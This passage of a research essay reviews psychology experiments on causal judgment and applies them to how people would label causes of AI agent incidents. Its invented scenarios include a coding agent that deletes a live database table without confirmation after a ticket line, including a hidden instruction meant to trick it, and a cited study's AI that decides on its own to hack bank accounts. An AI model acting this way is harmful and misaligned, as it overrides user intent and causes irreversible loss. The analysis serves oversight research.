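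If the company had a policy that agents must ask before deleting anything, the database incident would be almost the same situation. The line in the ticket would be rare but permitted, like the assistant's act, and the agent's habit would be usual but forbidden, like the professor's. Many people would then probably name the agent, not the ticket, as the cause.

The agent would behave the same way with or without the policy. But if annotators' answers were treated as correct, an explanation method that reported the habit would be scored as right only at a company with the policy.

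This prediction assumes that annotators know about the policy, which they might not if they only have the log. It also rests on a single story, so we can't tell from it how serious a breach must be to outweigh a given degree of rarity. Annotators might still pick a line that appears in one ticket in a million as the cause over the breach of a minor guideline.

McDonald points out that an event can be statistically normal relative to one reference class but not another. Running destructive commands without asking is usual for this agent, but it could be very unusual for coding agents in general, or for the engineers who used to do the work.

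People also apply their own moral rules when they judge causes. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) used stories about abortion and euthanasia and found that people with opposing moral views made opposing causal judgments. Those who thought abortion was wrong were more likely to say that a doctor who performed one had caused a further outcome.

People disagree about how much a coding agent should do without asking, so annotators could split in a similar way. Those who think agents should always confirm deletions would lean towards the habit, while those who think agents are meant to work without constant interruptions would lean towards the ticket. Even if they agreed on every fact in the log, a majority vote between them would partly measure how common each opinion is.

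### Traits that never vary

Cheng and Novick found that people don't count an ever-present factor as a cause at all. To explain this, they proposed that people compare occasions within a set suggested by the context, and treat a factor as a cause if the outcome varies with it across that set. Air contains oxygen whether or not there is a fire, so oxygen is only an enabling condition. Icard and colleagues imagine a world where people strike matches all the time but fires start only on the rare occasions when oxygen is present. In that world, people should be more willing to call oxygen the cause.

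Now suppose the agent never asks for confirmation, instead of skipping it 90% of the time. An annotator who sees only this agent's logs has nothing to compare the habit with, and may not mention it in any label. The habit's score differs slightly between the formal models. It is zero under the effect size model and 0.10 under the necessity-sufficiency model.

The annotator's view should change with the comparison. If half the logs came from a second agent that does ask, the habit of not asking would vary across the logs and correlate with the deletions. People who compare models, such as evaluators choosing between two agents, may therefore notice traits that people who monitor a single model miss.

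A rule might have the same effect. In Roxborough and Cumby's version, the professors always took pens, and participants still named the professor as the cause. So a constant trait can look like a cause if it breaks a rule, at least when the story states the rule. Labels are most likely to omit traits that a model shows in every run and that no rule forbids.

### Why norms matter

Psychologists disagree about what produces these effects. Hitchcock and Knobe think that norms change which alternatives people imagine. McDonald shows how this could work for the pens. People imagine a permitted act in place of the forbidden one and leave the permitted acts as they were. If the professor had taken no pen and the assistant had still taken one, a pen would have been left, so the professor made the difference. Once people imagine the professor behaving properly, the assistant makes no difference, because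 a pen is left whether or not the assistant takes one.

McDonald doesn't conclude that causation itself depends on norms. The assistant did make a difference compared with a morning when only the professor took a pen, but people don't tend to think of that morning.

Mark Alicke thinks people want to blame someone who behaves badly and then exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes his 1992 experiment about a driver who speeds home and collides with another car. Participants seemed to see the driver as more of a cause when he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than when he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present.

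Justin Sytsma later found that participants also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving, which is a fair reason to hold him more responsible for a crash. Sytsma thinks people aren't making a mistake, because "caused" in ordinary speech partly means "is responsible for".

Samland and Waldmann think norms affect people's answers because the test question is ambiguous. Asking whether the professor caused the problem could mean asking what used up the pens or who should be held responsible. In 2016 they reported five experiments that favoured this explanation over Alicke's and the one about imagined alternatives. In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, they predicted that norms would stop mattering if the task emphasised the causal mechanism more. When participants learned the causal information one trial at a time instead of reading it in a story, norms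 no longer influenced their causal judgments.

Güver and Kneer tested whether breaking a rule makes someone seem more of a cause of an outcome that the rule has nothing to do with. In their example, Mark is rollerblading on a footpath when a cat startles a pedestrian into his way. In their earlier work, most people said the cat caused the collision, but if the path was closed to rollerbladers, most said Mark did. The newer experiments used rules that were irrelevant, such as a requirement to wear a helmet, which wouldn't have protected the pedestrian, or plainly silly, such as a ban on skating in a grey shirt. Across five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants, participants still judged people who broke these rules to be more of a cause. Differences in what participants thought the rule-breaker knew, wanted or could have foreseen didn't explain this.

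Güver and Kneer conclude that the effect of norms is a bias that comes from blame. The result is hard to explain on Sytsma's view, because breaking a silly rule doesn't make anyone more responsible for a collision. It is also hard to explain on Hitchcock and Knobe's view, since Mark would still have hit the pedestrian if he had worn a blue shirt. One could reply that the rule forbade Mark to skate that day, so people who imagine him obeying it may picture him staying at home. That reply is less convincing for the helmet rule, because the obvious way to obey that rule is to wear a helmet. Güver and Kneer acknowledge that the result is compatible with Samland and Waldmann's explanation, because any rule could influence people who read the question as being about accountability.

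If breaking irrelevant rules also affects causal judgments about AI systems, annotators may see an agent as more of a cause of an outcome because of small breaches that had no effect on it. For example, an agent that wiped a database table might seem like more of a cause of the wipe if it had also ignored the company's format for commit messages.

### Testing the explanations without blame

Deflation is hard to explain by blame. When either person alone could set off the motion detector, participants rated Billy as less of a cause if he had broken a rule, although he was no less blameworthy. Icard and colleagues think this counts against any account that explains causal ratings by blame or responsibility, though they accept that blame could still have some separate effect. In their one story with a good outcome, in which two people get a car started, the rule-breaker's ratings rose less,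 perhaps because people don't like to give a thief credit.

Kominsky and colleagues removed the harm in another way. A woman finds the left half of a pair of bookends in an antique shop, and her husband Bill either buys or steals the right half. Owning a pair of bookends is nothing to blame anyone for, yet the 120 participants rated the wife as less of a cause of it when Bill stole his half (3.02) than when he bought it (4.78). Bill's rating rose by only 0.68 when he stole it, so participants weren't just moving a fixed amount of causation from one spouse to the other. People may still disapprove of the theft, though, so the story isn't entirely free of blame.

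In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) went further by using videos that showed no people and stopped before the outcome. In each video, two balls collided near a paddle and a forked tube, and one ball then headed for a goal. Before each video, the researchers told participants either that the balls weren't supposed to collide or that the paddle was supposed to do something other than what it did. After the video stopped, participants chose what "will cause" the ball to reach the goal.

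In the first experiment, with 275 participants, the odds of choosing a factor over its rival were about 3 to 14 times as high when it was the one that broke the norm, depending on the video. In a second experiment, with 359 participants, the odds were 6 to 14 times as high. The effect can therefore occur without anyone to blame or a bad outcome. If it carries over to safety reviews, reviewers predicting what could make an agent delete a database would select causes in much the same way as investigators explaining a deletion afterwards.

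A third experiment showed that people also favour the last event when they name a cause. In the database incident, the agent ran the command after reading the line, so people should be slightly more likely to name what the agent did.

The fourth experiment compared balls that participants took to be mere objects with balls that had faces and that participants were told people controlled. This time the norm was statistical. Participants first watched five videos in which the balls never collided or the paddle always moved. They saw the balls with faces as acting more intentionally, but this didn't detectably change which cause they chose. The estimate was imprecise, with 211 participants.

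Judgments of responsibility may still explain some of that experiment's result. When Henne and colleagues adjusted for how responsible participants thought the first ball was, the effect of the norm was no longer significant. They report that the effect remained significant after similar adjustments for the paddle, but the confidence intervals they give for those also include zero. They couldn't tell whether participants were thinking about responsibility in some thin sense or whether their choice of cause had shaped their answers about responsibility.

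None of this directly refutes Güver and Kneer, who limit their claim to people breaking rules. But if they are right about people, a similar-looking effect in judgments about balls and paddles needs a different explanation.

Gill and colleagues tested what happens when both factors break a norm. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts that breaking a norm raises a factor's causal rating more when the other factor breaks one too. In one of their stories, Sam and Brook take a library's only two copies of a new book, and the versions differ in whether each man slips his copy into his bag because he owes fees. Across five stories and 1,000 participants, breaking a norm raised a factor's rating by 2.30 points when the other factor followed the norm and by 2.75 when it didn't. In a second study, with 3,000 participants and stories about malfunctioning wires and organs, the corresponding increases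 were 0.98 and 1.55.

The pattern rules out the simple idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation among causes. It also favors the necessity-sufficiency model over the effect size model, which predicts this pattern only under certain conditions. Explanations based on blame or accountability could account for the result only if bad behavior increased blame more when someone else had also behaved badly, which Gill and colleagues leave for others to test.

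The pattern did not appear for rarity. In a reanalysis of Morris and colleagues' drawing game, being unlikely raised a draw's rating by about the same amount whether or not the other draw was unlikely. Rules and frequencies may affect causal judgments differently, or people may treat a game with stated odds as a puzzle.

This limits what the result can predict for the database incident, where the line is rare but not forbidden. The result better fits an incident in which both factors are forbidden, such as when someone hides an instruction in a ticket to trick the agent and the agent skips a required confirmation. The attack should then lower the habit's rating, but by less than if the agent had followed the rules.

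Imagined alternatives explain more of these results than blame does, because they also account for deflation, neutral outcomes and colliding balls. The results with irrelevant rules are the best evidence that imagined alternatives don't explain everything, at least when a person breaks the rule. Blame or accountability probably adds to the more general effect of imagined alternatives. How much it adds for AI systems depends on whether people blame software at all, which these experiments don't address.

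### What rewording the question would change

Suppose a team wants annotators to label why the agent deleted the table, and the company has a rule that agents must ask first. If Samland and Waldmann are right, the team can fix most of the problem by telling annotators to label what brought about the deletion, not who or what is at fault. The rule should then stop affecting the labels. The same instructions should help if Sytsma is right, since they would ask annotators to set aside part of what the word "cause" ordinarily means.

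If the effect is a bias of the kind Güver and Kneer describe, careful wording may not reduce it much, because people would sincerely misjudge how much the agent contributed. Hiding information from annotators might work better. They have less reason to blame the agent if they don't know that it broke a rule, or if they label the log before learning that the table held anything important.

If the effect comes from imagined alternatives, a clearer definition of "cause" would help less, because the annotator would still imagine the rare or forbidden thing not happening. Small changes of wording have already failed to remove the effect. Kominsky and colleagues asked whether Alex won "because of" the coin flip, and Gill and colleagues asked whether a machine buzzed "because" a wire touched the battery, neither of which sounds like an accusation.

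The team would have to supply the alternatives itself. It could ask whether the table would still exist if the agent had asked for confirmation, and whether it would if the ticket hadn't contained the line. Anyone who understands the incident will answer yes to both, which leaves less room to select just one factor as the cause. But someone must think of the habit before they can ask about it.

The format of the task may matter more than its wording. In *Demoralizing Causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery (2014) found kinds of causal thinking that moral considerations don't influence. Gill and colleagues report that when studies randomly gave people either a story or quantitative information, rules seemed to affect causal inference only for those given the story. Samland and Waldmann could reply that stories invite people to think about accountability, while defenders of imagined alternatives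 could reply that numbers make people stop using their ordinary way of thinking about causes.

Annotation falls somewhere between the story and learning-task formats. Reading a single incident report is like reading a story, while reviewing a spreadsheet of 500 runs is closer to a learning task.

Repetition could also weaken the effect. Gill and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Cushman and Mele in which people judged whether each act in a series was intentional, and norms affected the last judgment much less than the first. But participants in Henne and colleagues' first three experiments each judged six or eight videos, and the effect was still strong overall.

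Removing the influence of rules wouldn't necessarily improve the labels. Rarity still affects people's judgments when they get numbers instead of a story, as in the urn games. In the database incident, rarity leads people to blame the ticket, and only the rule leads them to blame the habit, which is the better thing to fix. If a team's instructions stopped annotators from thinking about the rule, more of their labels could name the ticket.

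## Experiments on control and intention

In the stories about pens and motion detectors, experimenters changed whether an act was rare or forbidden. In other experiments, they changed whether anyone could have acted differently or whether someone intended the outcome. None of these experiments involved AI systems, so any claims here about coding agents are predictions.

### What people imagine changing

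The standard experiment on control comes from *Event controllability in counterfactual thinking* (Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo, 1991). Participants read about a man who runs into several delays on his way home and arrives too late to save his dying wife. He chose one of the delays, a stop at a bar, but couldn't help the others, such as a blocked road. When participants imagined how things could have gone differently, they mostly removed the stop at the bar. This is called the controllability effect. When people imagine how someone could have avoided an outcome, they change what that person could control.

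Whether someone could control an event can matter more than whether the event was normal. People usually undo an odd event by imagining the ordinary one in its place. But Dixon and Byrne (2011) note that people also wish the man had skipped his *usual* stop at the bar, which replaces an ordinary event with an exceptional one. In the invented database incident, rarity draws attention to the line in the ticket and away from the agent's habit of deleting things without asking. If overseers think someone could easily have changed the habit, that should draw their attention back to it.

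Whether the act was reasonable also matters. McCloy and Byrne (2000), in *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, found that when people imagine how events could have gone differently, they change inappropriate controllable actions more than appropriate ones. Similarly, Dixon and Byrne describe a driver who took an unusual route to collect medicine for his sick wife. People given that reason don't focus on the route when they imagine alternatives. Overseers might likewise be less likely to imagine an AI agent asking for confirmation if it skipped that step to fix an outage quickly.

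### What people change and what they call the cause

What people call the cause of an event isn't always what they would change to prevent it. Suppose a drunk driver swerves and hits Mr Jones, who is driving home by an unusual route. Byrne (2016), in *Counterfactual Thought*, reports that people call the swerve the cause but say the accident wouldn't have happened if only Mr Jones had taken his usual route. In Byrne's view, people explain an outcome by picking out strong causes that go together with it, but when they think "if only", they look for a way to prevent it, often by removing something that enabled it.

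An enabler makes an outcome possible without bringing it about. In a story from *Causes, enablers, and the law*, Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush, and just as it is going out, Laura deliberately throws petrol on it. The fire burns down a neighbour's house. Mary's cigarette is the enabler and Laura's petrol is the cause.

Frosch and colleagues tested whether people undo enablers only because enablers tend to be controllable. They varied the controllability of the cause and the enabler separately. Participants preferred to undo the controllable event when only one was controllable. When the two events were equally controllable, they undid the enabler slightly more often than the cause. Control therefore explains much of the pattern but perhaps not all of it.

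*Thinking counterfactually* (Egan and colleagues, 2008) reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers that also measured blame. Participants preferred to undo the enabler, except when only the cause was controllable. But they tended to blame the cause more, regardless of whether either event was controllable. Because blame isn't the same as causation, this is only indirect evidence about causal judgments.

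The two kinds of thought are still connected. In another experiment that Byrne describes, a runner takes a painkiller, gets tired as a side effect and loses a race. People saw the painkiller as more of a cause when a different painkiller would have had no side effects than when it would have had the same side effects.

These findings don't refute the formal models, because the models score a factor across many imagined alternatives, while an "if only" answer may record just the first change that came to mind. But the findings do mean that researchers can't substitute "if only" answers for causal ratings.

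The distinction also matters for how a team words its questions to annotators. The agent's habit of skipping confirmation resembles an enabler, since it does no harm all day until the line in the ticket triggers the deletion. If Byrne is right, asking "How could we have avoided this?" should lead more annotators to name the habit than asking "What caused this?" But annotators wouldn't always name the best thing to fix. They might, for example, suggest that a driver hit by a drunk driver should have taken his usual route home, which wouldn't protect him from other drunk drivers.

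### Human actions in causal chains

*The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of causal chain. In an unfolding chain, each event brings about the next, like falling dominoes. In an opportunity chain, an earlier event makes a later one possible, as when someone lights a fire in a forest and a gust of wind then spreads the smoke. In a temporal chain, independent events happen one after another, as when three members of a family each feed the same fish, not knowing that the others have, and it dies of overfeeding.

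McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains of human actions and physical events that led to a bad outcome, such as a forest fire. Participants judged how well each event explained the outcome, how much it raised the outcome's probability, and how much control society could have over such events. They rated voluntary actions as better explanations than physical causes. Changes in probability generally did not predict this preference, but perceived social control helped explain it.

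This is the most direct evidence here that control affects explanations as well as "if only" thoughts. It would be stronger if the experimenters had varied control themselves. Participants might have rated a human action as more controllable because they already thought it was the better explanation.

Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people explaining the outcome of an unfolding chain tend to prefer the more recent cause when every event is physical. If the earlier event is a human action, they trace the outcome back to it. For example, if a landslide blocks a river and the river floods a village, people should favor the blocked river as the explanation, but if blasting set off the landslide, they should trace the flood back to the blasting. Their preferences were more closely related to how sufficient they thought each cause was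 than to how far the cause and the outcome varied together. Judgments of sufficiency explained part of the preference for human actions, and social control may explain some of it too.

The preference for recent physical causes may not be general. Reuter and colleagues cite older work in which people named the first event in an unfolding chain as the cause.

### Intention and foreseeability

A voluntary action can still have consequences that the person didn't want or expect. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate events in sequences that ended badly. Participants rated deliberate actions higher for both cause and blame than accidental actions or physical events, and they rated later events higher than earlier ones. In another experiment, actions got higher ratings for both when the outcome was highly foreseeable. Xiao and colleagues have since rerun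 that experiment and posted their data, materials and analysis scripts.

Lagnado and Channon think the results fit Alicke's theory that people exaggerate someone's causal role to justify blaming them. Henne and colleagues point out that the cause and blame ratings in this research were highly correlated. This could be because blame drove the causal ratings, or because participants took both questions to be about responsibility.

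*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) examines how people assign responsibility when one person acts on another's instructions. In the study's scenario, Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica, and she dies of her injuries. Participants rated each man's causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

| Version of the story | Participants | Adam (gave the instruction) | Ben (carried out the attack) |
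|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's intention unclear | 90 | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| Adam wanted Veronica dead | 136 across both versions | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Adam only wanted her "roughed up" | | 80.3 | 95.4 |

When the story left Adam's intention unclear, participants held him clearly less responsible than Ben. When it stated his intention, they did so only if he hadn't wanted Veronica to die. Whether Ben meant to kill her had no detectable effect on the difference between the two men's ratings. Cheung and colleagues connect this to a legal rule under which someone who starts a chain of events can be relieved of responsibility for the outcome if another person's later act is free, deliberate and informed. A crucial test is whether the later act was reasonably foreseeable. Participants didn't go as far as the law can, since Adam's rating never dropped below 75. The ratings may also have had little room to vary,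 because every version involved a death.

In another version, Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg, which later causes her to fall down the stairs and die. Participants rated both men as somewhat less responsible in this version, though the difference was barely significant.

The customer who asked the agent to clear "stale" records presumably wanted to delete some old entries, not a live table, which makes the customer more like the version of Adam who only wanted Veronica roughed up. If people judge the agent as they judged Ben, they should hold it more responsible than the customer for the deletion. This is the opposite of what rarity predicts, and none of these experiments compares the two effects. The question about being "causally responsible" is also the kind that Samland and Waldmann consider ambiguous.

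### Order and rule-breaking

Reuter and colleagues studied how the order of events interacts with breaking a rule. In their story, Alice and Zoe work for the same company. Nobody knows that if two people are logged in to the central computer at once, it sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. They recruited 2,022 people and asked 1,283 of them who caused the outcome. Participants could answer Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure".

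When the women logged in at the same time, 81.5% of participants said both caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, only 39.5% said both did, and 43.9% named only the later one. Neither formal model includes the order of events, so neither predicts this difference.

In other versions, a company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that one person was always free to answer the phone. Zoe broke the policy. When both women logged in at nine, 80.4% of participants named Zoe alone. When Zoe logged in first and Alice's login set off the email, 62.7% still named Zoe alone, and only 14.7% named Alice. The broken rule almost cancelled the effect of order, although it had nothing to do with the email.

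In the database incident, the agent's command came after the line in the ticket, which makes people more likely to pick the command as the cause. If the company had told customers never to put instructions to the agent in a ticket, people would probably lean towards the ticket instead, even though it came first. This assumes that they judge a customer and an agent as they would two employees.

Reuter and colleagues also tested versions in which the computer deleted important work emails instead of sending an empty one. When the women logged in together and no rule applied, 43.2% of participants said that neither of them caused the deletion, compared with 11.1% for the empty email. Neither Alicke's theory nor Hitchcock and Knobe's had predicted this result. Participants barely blamed either woman in any version without a rule. Some may have thought that the computer system was at fault, but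 that wasn't one of the possible answers.

A labelling form could have the same problem. If it offers only "the ticket" and "the agent", an annotator who thinks the real problem was the agent's access to the live database has no good answer.

### Readers, observers and people who were there

All these participants read about things that happened to somebody else. Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues (2007) showed in eight studies, reported in *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*, that people who live through an event imagine different changes to it than readers do. The Association for Psychological Science describes the procedure in *Shoulda, Woulda, Coulda…*. Players chose between two sealed envelopes, supposedly containing an easy and a difficult maths problem, but both problems were nearly impossible to solve in the time allowed. After failing, the players wrote down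 how things could have gone better for them. Other participants read a story about someone who made the same choice and failed, then wrote down how things could have gone better for that person.

Readers tended to wish that the person had picked the other envelope, while players tended to imagine changes to the task, such as having a calculator. The difference appeared even when nobody could have blamed the players for their choice, which suggests that they were not making excuses. Girotto and colleagues concluded that players and readers rely on different information.

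People who watch also respond like players. In *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (2011), observers who saw someone choose a harder task and fail thought about other ways to solve it, while people who read about it thought about the easier task. An overseer who watches an agent work may therefore wish it had done the job differently, while one who reads the log later may wish nobody had given it the job.

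The same split appears when the outcome depends on two people. In *"If Only" Counterfactual Thoughts about Cooperative and Uncooperative Decisions in Social Dilemmas* (Pighin, Byrne and Tentori, 2021), people played games in which each player chose whether to cooperate. Whether they won or lost, players imagined the *other* player choosing differently. Readers imagined the main character choosing differently after a bad outcome, but after a good one they imagined changes to things outside that person's control. By analogy, an engineer whose agent deleted a table might wish that the agent had acted differently, while an outside reviewer might wish that the engineer had.

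At least one real engineer, Alexey Grigorev, did the opposite. After his website lost its database, he wrote that he had relied on the agent too much. This may be because people focus more on their own actions when they started the activity themselves (*Do episodic counterfactual thoughts focus on personally controllable action?*), and Grigorev had chosen to let the agent make the changes.

Asking about the future may help when the people explaining an outcome were involved in it. Byrne reports that after trying to solve puzzles, people say things would have gone better with more time, but when they think about the next attempt, they say they will concentrate more. A team could therefore ask its engineers both what went wrong and what they would change before running the agent again.

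### Two predictions for AI oversight

These experiments suggest two ways in which control and intention could affect explanations of AI behavior. Both are inferences.

Overseers who can edit a model's prompt (the text given to it) but not its weights (the numbers inside it that training sets) may favour explanations based on the prompt. In the database incident, a company that uses another firm's model can change the ticket template or add an instruction to confirm deletions, but it may be unable to retrain the model. Its staff might then say that the agent deleted the table because of the wording of the ticket or instructions, and not mention training.

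The link McClure and colleagues found between social control and explanation partly supports this prediction. The prediction is about what the person judging can control, as in Collingwood's example of the driver and the hill, but the experiments mostly varied or measured what a character in a story, or society in general, could control. The maths players also wished for changes they had no power to make, so an engineer who wrote the prompt might well wish for a better model. The prediction fits outside reviewers better than it fits people who set up the agent. To test it, researchers could give every annotator the same log, let some edit the prompt and others retrain the model, and compare their labels.

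A preference for prompt-based explanations would sometimes be justified. If an instruction to confirm deletions reliably stops them, its absence is causally relevant and easy to fix. The preference becomes a problem when the model behaves the same way under many other prompts, because staff would then keep rewriting prompts without learning what to expect from the model.

Overseers who see a model as a deliberate agent may also stop tracing causes once they reach its choice, and overlook its training. Hilton and colleagues found that people look past a recent physical event to a human action behind it. Overseers should similarly be more likely to look for whoever trained the agent or gave it access if they see the deletion as a machine malfunctioning than if they see it as a free choice.

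Byrne describes a related difference between causes and reasons. When a shortage of staff leads a library to close early, people imagine that there had been no shortage. When Paul goes to a party because he wants to see old friends, people imagine that he hadn't gone, but not that he hadn't wanted to see them. If overseers think the ticket gave the agent a reason to delete the table, they will probably wish that the agent hadn't run the command. If they think the ticket merely triggered the command, they will probably wish that the line hadn't been in the ticket. They would be unlikely to think of the training first in either case.

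But "overlook" may be too strong. Reuter and colleagues report that in McClure's opportunity chains, people named both events as causes when both were human actions. People also still judged Adam highly responsible, although Ben carried out the attack. In Henne and colleagues' videos, giving the balls faces made them seem more intentional but did not detectably change which cause people chose. Overseers who see the model as deliberate might still name its training as a cause when asked about it, but give it less weight. Researchers could test this by describing the same deletion in mechanical terms to some people and as a decision to others, then asking both groups to rate how far the training caused it.

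## Experiments in which people assign causes for AI harm

Some researchers have asked people directly who caused a harm involving an AI system. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments. Other studies compare how people judge AI systems with how they judge humans who did the same thing, and their results differ on whether people judge the AI or the human more harshly.

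### An AI that hacks bank accounts

Carro and Lagnado used versions of one story in all five studies. Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a popular AI system, asks it to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself that hacking accounts at Zonda National Bank is the best way to do this, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. As in the invented database incident, the harm requires both a request and an AI that would respond to it badly.

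Members of the public from the UK and the US read about a fictional crime and rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the outcome. They also rated each party's blame, how well it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the outcome would have been without its contribution. The participants judged *who* caused a harm, not which words in the request, or which trait of the model, led it to choose hacking. An annotator who labels an explanation has to answer that second kind of question, so the results apply to annotation only by analogy.

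In the first study, 50 people gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and Henry 42.2. Several effects from the earlier experiments predict this gap, since the AI broke the law, Henry did nothing unusual, and the AI acted last. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of their answers mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Henry told the AI to get the money by hacking the bank. Another version repeated the original story. In a third, Henry only talked about his political ambitions, and the AI decided both to seek money and to steal it. The table gives the average causal ratings from all five studies.

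| Study | Version | Human user | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI chose to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| 2 | User ordered the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| | AI chose to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| | AI chose the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| 3 (roles swapped) | AI ordered the hack, human did it | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| | AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
| 4 (developer added) | User ordered the hack | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
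| | AI chose to hack | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 (AI in two parts) | User ordered the hack | 88.7 | Language model 51.8, acting tool 56.7 | |
| | AI chose to hack | 25.0 | Language model 68.7, acting tool 78.4 | |

When Henry ordered the hack, people saw him as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out. By contrast, Cheung and colleagues had found that when one man told another to attack someone, participants usually held the attacker more responsible. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as less free to refuse. Once the AI could choose the means, letting it choose the goal as well made no detectable difference. Henry still received a causal rating of 48.0 when he only talked about his plans.

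The customer's sentence in the database incident falls between the first two versions of this study. It asked the agent to delete "stale" records, but the agent picked the table. An annotator who reads the sentence as an order should lean towards naming the ticket as the cause, and one who reads it as a vague request should lean towards naming the agent. Two annotators could therefore name different causes because they disagree about how specific the sentence was.

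### The same act by a human or an AI

In the third study, 160 new participants read stories in which the AI gave the instruction and Henry hacked the bank. In comparisons between this study and the second, a human always got a higher rating than an AI in the same role, by 13 to 26 points. For example, a human who ordered a hack got 82.0, while an AI that gave the same order got 56.3.

The two conditions differed in more than the swap. The story called the AI "rogue" when it ordered the hack, and people may have found it odd that an AI wanted money for its own political campaign. The two samples also differed in average age by about seven years. But the gap is large and appears both for giving the instruction and for doing the hacking.

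Other studies have found conflicting results. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, who read about driving mistakes that led to crashes. They rated automated cars as slightly more causal and slightly more blameworthy than human drivers who made the same mistakes. Rarity doesn't explain these differences, because participants expected mistakes more from automated cars, and an expected mistake should seem less like a cause. People may instead hold automated cars to a higher standard, which would make the same mistake a worse breach of a prescriptive norm.

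In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about "Jarvis", who uses a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame. When people nearby fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. When the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody was harmed.

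Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, people might be least likely to attribute the worst outcomes to the AI. But the experiment measured blame, not causation, and Stuart and Kneer leave the explanation open.

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) reports a therapy study in which a patient harms herself a few hours after talking to either a human helpline worker or a chatbot. The 298 participants gave the worker and the chatbot similar ratings for cause and blame. But when the worker showed little empathy, participants rated him as more of a cause than the founder who ran the training, whereas they rated the chatbot and its designer about the same. People seem more ready to trace a chatbot's behavior back to its designer than a worker's behavior back to a trainer.

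Part of the disagreement may come from whether participants judge one party or two. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes of its own experiments that asking about two parties together can prompt people to compare them. In the studies by Franklin and colleagues and by Stuart and Kneer, each participant judged only one driver or one Jarvis. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked about cars in which a human and a machine share the driving. When only one of them made a mistake, people saw that one as the cause, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, which reports almost 5,000 respondents. This resembles the bank story in which the human and the AI both did wrong.

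People who judge a human and a machine side by side don't always favor the machine, though. Three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, with no difference between humans and machines. These findings don't give AI teams a general rule for correcting their annotators' judgments, such as adding a fixed amount to every rating of an AI, because the comparison changes with what the AI did, what it knew and who else was involved.

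### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study gives some evidence against the last section's prediction that people who see an AI as making a choice might stop at that choice and neglect its training. The 159 participants learned of a failing by the company that developed the AI. In scenarios where the AI chose to hack, the developer hadn't tested it properly. In scenarios where Henry ordered the hack, the developer had learned in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors.

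Participants rated the developer at about 80 in both versions. When the AI chose to hack, the developer's rating was slightly, but not significantly, higher than the AI's. So people do name an early cause when they learn from a story that it happened and that someone did wrong. But an annotator reading the log of the database deletion would see nothing about how anyone trained or tested the agent.

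Carro and Lagnado also conclude that bringing in the developer lowers the user's rating but not the AI's. Where the AI chose to hack, Henry's rating was 50.9 in the second study and 38.1 in the fourth. But the second study also included a paragraph in which Henry tells a court that he wanted money for a political campaign, which the fourth left out. The first study left it out too, and Henry's rating there was 42.2. That is only 4 points higher than in the fourth study, a difference that could easily be chance with samples this small. However, the fourth study's story gave Henry a new failing, since he went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, and this might have hidden a larger drop.

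The developer had a clearer effect on what participants thought would have happened without Henry. When Henry ordered the hack and the story didn't mention a developer, they put the chance of the same outcome without his contribution at 24 out of 100. This rose to 59 when they knew that the developer had released an AI with a known ability to attack banks, perhaps because they reasoned that somebody else would have asked for the same thing. Yet they didn't see Henry as less of a cause, rating him 85.7 with the developer in the story and 82.0 without.

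The database incident could produce the same split. People who know about the agent's habit might realize that another ticket would eventually have led to a deletion, yet still name this ticket as the cause. A team therefore can't learn from a causal rating whether removing one trigger would help.

### Describing the same AI in parts

In the fifth study, 160 participants read a version of the story that described the AI as two parts instead of one system. A language model interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" retrieved passwords and transferred the money. The events were otherwise the same.

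The new description made little difference when Henry ordered the hack. When the AI chose to hack, Henry's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0. People rated the acting tool, which carried out the plan, as more of a cause (78.4) than the language model, which made the plan (68.7). Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's rating also fell, from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The average for the two parts is about 73.5.

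The missing paragraph about Henry's campaign also complicates this comparison. Measured from the 42.2 he got in the first study, his rating fell by 17 points instead of 26. That drop is still large and hard to attribute to chance.

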